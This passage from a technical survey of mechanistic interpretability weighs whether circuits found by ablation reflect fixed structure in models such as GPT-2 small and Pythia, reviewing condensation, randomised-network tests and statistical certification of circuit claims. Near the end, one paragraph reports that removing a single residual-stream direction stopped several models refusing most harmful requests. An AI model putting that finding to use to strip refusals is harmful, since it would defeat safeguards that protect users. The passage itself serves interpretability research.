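Training can create these circuits in sparse models, but ordinary models may not contain them. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues expect that they will never match the most capable ones. To connect the two kinds, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned maps between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and mapped the change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model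 became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. The effect was weaker in a second example. But they had trained the sparse model and the maps to make such translations work, so a good match is weak evidence that the ordinary model already had the same circuit.

### Condensing a circuit that already exists

*Circuit Condensation* starts closer to ordinary models, with a pretrained model from which it repeatedly removes the edges with the lowest EAP-IG scores. After each cut, it trains an adapter, a small set of added weights, so that the remaining circuit reproduces the original model's output. It undoes the cut if accuracy on the task falls by more than 5 percentage points or if the model becomes more than 5 per cent worse, by a standard measure, at predicting other text.

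Across four tasks and eight models, the condensed circuits were smaller than those EAP-IG found in the unmodified models in 30 of 32 cases, by an average factor of 8.1. The same search without training gave larger circuits than condensation in 29 cases, by an average factor of 7.4. The reduction therefore came from changing the weights rather than from a better search, so the smallest circuits were probably not available in the original models.

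Small circuits allow checks that would take too long on larger ones. The paper tested every subset of the edges in each of 19 circuits with at most 13 edges, and 11 of the circuits contained no smaller circuit that could do the task. In every circuit where it ablated edges in pairs, some pairs had a joint effect that differed from the sum of their separate effects, so even a circuit of three edges cannot be understood one edge at a time.

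The condensed circuits drew on structure already in the original model. In the median case, the larger circuit from the unmodified model contained all of the condensed circuit's edges, but only 8 per cent of a random set of edges of the same size. The condensed circuits gave the same answer as the original model on 96.5 per cent of test prompts. They also predicted the original model's mistakes better than equally small circuits from the unmodified model did in 10 of the 11 cases where the comparison was possible.

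The IOI results show how training can still change the mechanism. Wang and colleagues' account implies that reversing the signal from the S-inhibition heads should reverse the answer. It did so on 93 per cent of prompt pairs in the condensed circuit, but on only 64.5 per cent in unmodified GPT-2 small. The published explanation therefore fits the condensed circuit better than the model it was written for. The condensed circuit had 24 heads, 17 of them from the published circuit, and had lost three of the eight backup heads. Condensation seems to have strengthened one route through the model and discarded others that the original model uses or can fall back on.

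A condensed model is also a different network, so its stability cannot show that the original had a fixed circuit. The condensed model's circuit depends on the ablation, because the model learned in training to work with activations from other prompts in place of the missing edges. This may be why two of the documentation circuits scored zero under mean ablation.

### Whether the weights are enough

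A model's weights are fixed before anyone chooses a prompt or an ablation, so a complete description of them would not depend on either choice. But a circuit leaves out most of the weights, and researchers can justify omitting a weight only by specifying a task it is irrelevant to. The string-closing circuit omits 32 of its main components' 41 connections because closing strings does not require them, but some of those connections might make up the whole circuit for another task.

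Modular addition comes closest to avoiding the choice. Researchers can test every input, and the waves run through most of the network, so the account has to leave out relatively little. Weights, activations and ablations all support the account, so it is hard to dismiss as a summary of one kind of perturbation. A trained network can therefore have fixed structure, at least when the task is small and regular.

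In ordinary language models, evidence from weights has so far covered small parts of the computation, such as head 10.7 in GPT-2 small. McDougall and colleagues worked out from the weights alone that this head attends most to earlier copies of the word the model is predicting, and usually makes that word less likely. They did this without ablation or a set of prompts, but they had to choose which paths through the model to follow. They also had to run the model on text to estimate how much of the head's effect this behaviour explains.

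## Which tests would tell the two views apart

When what a circuit does cannot be determined from the weights, experiments are needed to decide between the two views. An experiment can help only if its result could show that at least one view is wrong. The table lists six tests. An "arbitrary circuit" is a random one of the same size.

| Test | Fixed-structure view expects | What would embarrass it | Local-summary view expects | What would embarrass it |
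|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the effects of a kind of intervention not used in discovery | Predictions about as accurate as for the original kind | Predictions no better than an arbitrary circuit's | Predictions no better than an arbitrary circuit's | Accurate predictions for several new kinds |
| Transfer the circuit to new inputs | Little loss wherever the model still does the task | A collapse on inputs the model handles well | A collapse | Little loss on clearly different inputs |
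| Vary the strength of the perturbation | One circuit that predicts the effect at every strength | Different circuits for weak and strong perturbations, each failing outside its own range | Different circuits for weak and strong perturbations | One circuit that predicts the whole curve |
| Repeat the discovery on new samples | Circuits that converge as the samples grow | Different circuits however large the samples | No firm prediction | Nothing |
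| Run the same method on a randomised network | Much worse circuits | Equally good circuits | No firm prediction | Nothing |
| Compare the circuit with the weights | Connections in the weights that match the circuit's edges | No better match than for arbitrary components | No better match than for arbitrary components | Roles worked out from the weights that later ablations confirm |

Repeating the discovery and randomising the network cannot provide evidence against the local-summary view, because a summary of a model's responses can be perfectly repeatable and a random network also has responses to summarise.

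The comparison with an arbitrary circuit matters because a circuit that contains most of the model will predict almost anything well. A circuit that clearly beats an arbitrary one, but does much worse than it did under the original conditions, is evidence against both pure views. Researchers should also write down their predictions before running the experiment. Otherwise a defender of fixed structure can say that the new intervention tested something different, and a defender of the local-summary view can say that it was too similar to the old one. Ablating two components together is a demanding version of the first test, because self-repair makes it hard to predict the effects of joint ablations from those of single ones.

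Varying the strength of an intervention is informative only if researchers also test each circuit outside the range where they found it. Ahmad and colleagues came close to this when they fitted straight lines to later components' responses, but they tested the lines only at doses between those they had fitted. Predicting responses beyond the fitted range would be a harder test, because almost any smooth curve looks straight over a short distance.

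### What repeating the search can show

Resampling the prompts, changing the random seed and narrowing a confidence interval all measure how precisely an experiment estimates its result. They leave the intervention and the kind of input unchanged, so they cannot distinguish the two views. Researchers still need them to interpret the other tests. For example, Bayat Makou and colleagues could tell that word frequency had little effect on Pythia's copying circuits only because they knew how much the circuits varied when they repeated the search on words of the same frequency.

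Repeating the search also doesn't show why the circuits differ. In GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues found that the overlap scores from resampled prompts sometimes fell into separate clusters. This could happen because the search switches between a few distinct circuits, or because a handful of edges are near the cut-off. Larger datasets would help to distinguish these explanations, since they reduce sampling noise but wouldn't stop the search from switching between circuits that score equally well.

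This limits what we can conclude from the minimum Jaccard index of 0.8 that they suggest for calling a circuit stable. Two circuits of 20 edges each would need to share about 18 edges to reach it. If a circuit has 10 edges and three of them have equally good substitutes, the search picks one of each pair at random. The average index is then 0.75, so the circuit fails even though every version of it works. If only two edges have substitutes, the average is 0.83 and the circuit passes, although the two models differ only in whether one more edge has a substitute.

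A circuit can also pass without being unique. If two edges can replace each other and ACDC always tests them in the same order, it will keep the same one every time, and the overlap score will not reveal the alternative. The score tends to rise with the number of prompts, so a circuit might fail with 100 prompts and pass with 10,000 although the model has not changed. A low score is a good reason not to publish a particular list of edges as definitive, but a high score is weak evidence of fixed structure. The score would be more informative if reported with the size of the dataset and a check of how well each circuit performs on the samples that produced the others.

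### Searching a network that has learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose activity predicted the emotions in the pictures, because the analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes an equivalent test for neural networks, which is to rerun the whole method on copies of the network with random weights.

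If B is the number of random copies, the p-value is

p = (1 + the number of random copies that score at least as well as the trained network) / (B + 1).

With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. With 100 copies, it is 0.0099.

The paper demonstrates the test on probes, simple classifiers trained to read information from a network's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT, a language model, distinguished positive from negative film reviews much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the same layer in 100 random copies of the model. When the probes identified parts of speech instead, only those on the middle layers did significantly better than in the random copies. A random network scrambles the words it receives without destroying all the information in them, so a probe can succeed even if training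 the network contributed nothing.

What the test shows depends on which parts of the model are randomised. In an experiment on Pythia-160m, a probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names before the first layer had processed them, with an R² of about 0.45. The researchers therefore kept the trained word vectors in the random copies and randomised only the layers above. If they had randomised everything, they could have credited the layers with geographical structure that was already in the word vectors.

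The usual measure of a circuit's faithfulness is poorly suited to this test because it divides by the difference between the model's scores on clean and corrupted prompts, which is close to zero in an untrained network. A better comparison would limit the circuits to the same size and count how often each chooses the right answer. If a search found circuits in untrained copies of GPT-2 small that chose the right name as often as those in the trained model, finding a circuit in the trained model would not be evidence of anything it had learned. If the untrained copies did much worse, we could conclude that training matters to the circuit, but not that the circuit is unique or would survive a different ablation.

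### Certifying a score

Certified Interventional Fidelity, which Asiaee proposed in July 2026, bounds the average scores described earlier. Each score is averaged over a declared distribution of inputs and interventions.

Asiaee tested it on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The explanations were simplified versions of the network that kept only some of the 512 units in its second hidden layer. Asiaee applied the mild and severe swaps to the kept units, made the matching swaps in the original network, and checked whether the two networks still gave the same answer.

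| How the 256 kept units were chosen | Agreement, 10% chance of a swap | Agreement, 50% chance of a swap |
|---|---|---|
| Units that vary most between images | 99.0% | 68.9% |
| Units chosen to stand in for the rest through learned formulas | 98.4% | 55.9% |
| Units picked at random | 95.4% | 52.1% |

All three simplified networks could be certified as agreeing with the original at least 90 per cent of the time under mild swaps, but none could under severe swaps. The mild test is easy to pass, since even a random half of the units agreed with the original on 95.4 per cent of tests. A paper that reported only a score of 99 per cent on the mild test would therefore give little reason to think its explanation was better than an arbitrary one. The severe test separates the best simplification from the random one by 17 percentage points, although both scores look poor.

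The number of tests needed for a given precision follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of values between 0 and 1. For an error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ, the researcher needs

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For 95 per cent confidence and an error of at most 0.02, the number of tests needed is 3.689/0.0008, or 4,612 rounded up. Another 100,000 tests with mild swaps would provide no evidence about severe swaps.

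This formula assumes that the researcher chooses the number of tests in advance. Someone who checks the result repeatedly and stops when it looks good is more likely to be misled by luck. Asiaee's bounds allow for this by dividing the permitted chance of error, δ (here 5 per cent), among all possible stopping points. The share for stopping after n tests is 6δ/(π²n²), and these shares add up to δ. This requires a larger sample, about 31,000 tests for an error of at most 0.02.

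A second method usually needs far fewer tests. For each possible value of the true average, it calculates the winnings of an imaginary gambler who bets against that value at odds that would be fair if it were correct. If the value is correct, the gambler has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever multiplying the stake by 20, so the method rules out a value once the gambler reaches that multiple. It rules out wrong values quickly when the scores vary little. For the simplified network in the table's middle row, certifying at least 95 per cent agreement under mild swaps took 342 tests instead of 9,849.

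Asiaee also lets researchers test interventions more often if they seem likely to cause failures. If an intervention makes up 1 per cent of the declared distribution but 4 per cent of the tests, each of its results gets a quarter of the usual weight, so the average still describes the declared distribution. This did not reduce the number of tests needed in Asiaee's comparisons. Ordinary sampling needed a median of 88 tests to show that one explanation was poor, while sampling that learned from earlier failures needed 118.

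On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, Asiaee copied the activations of sets of 3 to 13 heads from the clean prompt into the run on the corrupted prompt. The sets' average recoveries ranged from 95.9 to 97.2 per cent of the lost logit difference, with each recovery capped at 100 per cent. Using the betting method, Asiaee certified a recovery of at least 90 per cent after 110 tests for the three-head set and 102 for the 13-head set. These scores are precise, but they give little reason to prefer the three-head circuit or the 13-head circuit over the other.

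The GPT-2 results compare circuits of different sizes under one kind of patching, so they do not show how much the recovery depends on the choice of intervention. Asiaee's evidence on this comes from the digit network. When each unit had at most a 20 per cent chance of being swapped, three measures of disagreement gave similar scores, between 0.94 and 0.99. At 50 per cent, counting how often the networks' answers differed gave a score of 0.67, while comparing their probabilities gave 0.58, and the confidence intervals did not overlap. Judging by Miller and colleagues' results for the 26-head circuit, changing the ablation could move a GPT-2 circuit's score by far more than these confidence intervals suggest.

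Asiaee says the procedure addresses estimation, not identification. It can establish that a circuit scores at least 0.95 on the declared tests, but a rival circuit might score just as well.

### An audit of 50 image networks

Choosing tests on which rival explanations disagree can distinguish them better than running more tests. In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) audited 50 small networks this way. Each image showed three handwritten digits. If the first digit was below 5, the network had to report whether the second digit was 5 or more. Otherwise, it had to report whether the third digit was 5 or more.

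In the images available to the auditor, large digits were always red and small ones always green, so a network could answer correctly using either shape or colour. Networks trained on such images used colour and scored 100 per cent on new images of the same kind. Those trained with less reliable colours mostly used shape and scored 98.6 per cent. Accuracy therefore could not show which cue a network used, and it was slightly higher for the networks that had learned the wrong one, colour.

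Interventions on the images separated them. The auditor could recolour a digit or replace it with one of the other size. The intended rule based on shape gave the wrong prediction for networks that read colour in 52 per cent of the interventions that changed one or two of these properties.

For each of three digits, a network might respond to shape, to colour, to either one, or only to both together, which gives 4³ = 64 possible explanations. Khanzadeh and colleagues' method chooses the least demanding intervention for which the remaining explanations make different predictions, then discards those that don't match the network's output. It stops when the remaining explanations make the same prediction for every permitted intervention. It never needed more than six interventions, and no method could guarantee fewer in the worst case. Whenever the right explanation was among the 64, the remaining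 explanations correctly predicted the network's output for all 21 interventions that changed one or two properties.

In these networks, a few interventions were therefore enough to find an explanation that predicted the results of other interventions, which we would not expect if the pure local-summary view were right. But Khanzadeh and colleagues had built each network with one internal unit for each digit, so they knew where to look and what form the explanation could take. Researchers searching through GPT-2 small don't know either of these things at the start.

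In ten of the 50 networks, an internal unit encoded the size of the first digit but did not affect the output, which depended on a separate pathway that detected the digit's colour. When the auditor changed only the images, the method correctly predicted these networks' behaviour. When the auditor could also change the internal units, none of the 64 candidate explanations was correct, but the method still reached agreement in every run, and every certificate it issued was wrong.

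The method failed without warning because it tests only interventions for which the explanations make different predictions. All 64 explanations predicted that flipping the internal unit would make the network use a different digit, so the method never tested that prediction. Testing 20 random interventions exposed the error in 93 per cent of cases. If an explanation is wrong about a fraction ρ of the permitted interventions, ln(1/β)/ρ random checks will find a mistake with probability of at least 1 − β. Twenty checks are enough to catch, with 95 per cent probability, an explanation that is wrong about 15 per cent of the permitted interventions. Researchers who compare rival circuits could add such checks with little extra work, but would need to draw them from the full class of interventions that the circuit is meant to cover.

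### What a claim costs to establish

Some claims about circuits need far more trials than others. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, show that the cost depends on how hard it is to distinguish the network from the most similar network for which the claim would be false. They measure this by D, the average evidence that one trial provides against that alternative when the researcher chooses the trials as well as possible. If the permitted chance of wrongly asserting the claim is α, then any method that is sure to establish it when it is true needs at least

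ln(1/α) / D

trials on average.

If D is zero, no number of trials can tell the two views apart. He and colleagues describe two small networks with identical outputs but different internal connections. Testing inputs and outputs could never distinguish them, but recording one internal unit gave odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. The same limit applies to two circuits that predict the same result for every permitted intervention.

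Their tests on language models use pairs of prompts with different right answers. They take the outputs that a set of heads produced at the last token of one prompt and insert them while the model processes the other. The intervention succeeds if the model then prefers the first prompt's answer. Suppose the claim is that some set of heads succeeds more than 90 per cent of the time, and the best set's true success rate is μ. Then

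D = μ ln(μ/0.9) + (1 − μ) ln((1 − μ)/0.1).

| True success rate of the best set | Minimum average number of trials, α = 0.05 |
|---|---|
| 95% | 180 |
| 92% | 1,260 |
| 91% | 5,230 |

Halving the distance from the threshold roughly quadruples the amount of testing needed. In simulated tests on ten training runs of Pythia-160m, the median amount was 2.3 times the minimum.

Small samples often gave wrong answers near the threshold. When He and colleagues estimated success rates from 100 prompts and took the estimates at face value, they asserted 38 per cent of the claims that were false by half a percentage point. With 2,000 prompts, they still asserted 16 per cent of them.

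The number of trials a test needs also depends on the form of the claim. A researcher can show that three heads are enough by finding one set of three that works, but showing that no smaller set is enough means ruling out every head on its own and every pair. In the seven instruction-tuned models that He and colleagues tested, with up to 7.6 billion parameters, this took about 1,000 trials for the individual heads and between 100,000 and 300,000 for the pairs. They also tested 223 claims that a certain number of heads was enough and established 220 of them, using between 32 and about 45,000 trials for each. The number of trials fell within the range they had recorded beforehand in 89 per cent of cases, so researchers can often tell in advance whether testing a claim is feasible.

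The same method was applied to refusal, the models' tendency to turn down harmful requests. In five models, with 120 to 200 trials, for more than 90 per cent of such requests, removing one direction from the residual stream stopped the model from refusing. This is evidence that the model's refusals depend on the direction, but not that the direction is the whole mechanism.

The results also explain some disagreements about circuit size. With a 90 per cent threshold, a circuit has two heads if the best pair succeeds on 90.1 per cent of prompts, but at least three if a little more training lowers that rate to 89.9 per cent, although the model has barely changed. In one run of Pythia-160m, accuracy on the IOI task stayed between 94 and 100 per cent from step 20,000 onward, while the smallest set of heads that worked changed size 12 times between the checkpoints tested. Small shifts across the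 threshold cannot account for all of these changes, however, because the best single head's success rate fell from a peak of 93 per cent to 29 per cent.

One result supports uniqueness. In five models with the same design as GPT-2 small, trained from different random starts, He and colleagues tested every pair of heads. Exactly one of the 10,296 pairs in each model succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time, so the circuit was unique for this intervention, threshold and size. DiscoGP found many different IOI circuits in GPT-2 small, but they had to pass a much looser test and could use hundreds of edges.

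### One claim, rewritten

In GPT-2 small, He and colleagues found that no single attention head or pair of heads was enough, but a set of three was. Someone might summarise this as "GPT-2 small identifies the indirect object with a circuit of three attention heads."

He and colleagues tested every head, every pair, and every larger set drawn from the 14 most influential heads on the same 2,048 pairs of prompts, so sampling noise is not a problem for this claim, at least on those prompts. But the count of three heads depends on the 90 per cent threshold. The phrase "a circuit of three attention heads" also suggests that these heads do the whole task, while the evidence shows only that changing their outputs is enough to change the answer.

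All the evidence comes from one kind of intervention at one strength, in which each head's output at the last token is either exchanged completely or left alone. This cannot detect the duplicate-token heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit, which act earlier, at the second "John". The three heads and Wang and colleagues' 26 are therefore answers to different questions. Mean or zero ablation might also make the three heads look more or less important, and the exchange experiment gives no basis for predicting either result.

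The prompts came from 12 templates, and the two in each pair differed only in which name was repeated. A useful test of transfer would use prompts that mention the recipient several times, which made the 26-head circuit less faithful. Running the same search on untrained copies of GPT-2 small would show how often three heads can control a preference between two names without training. The claim also doesn't cover how the heads' weights produce the effect.

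The evidence supports only a limited claim about GPT-2 small, tested on 2,048 pairs of prompts that differ only in which name is repeated. Replacing the outputs of three particular attention heads at the last token with those from the other prompt makes the model rank the other prompt's answer above the original more than 90 per cent of the time. No single head or pair of heads in GPT-2 small has this effect, but in each of the five retrained models one pair is enough.
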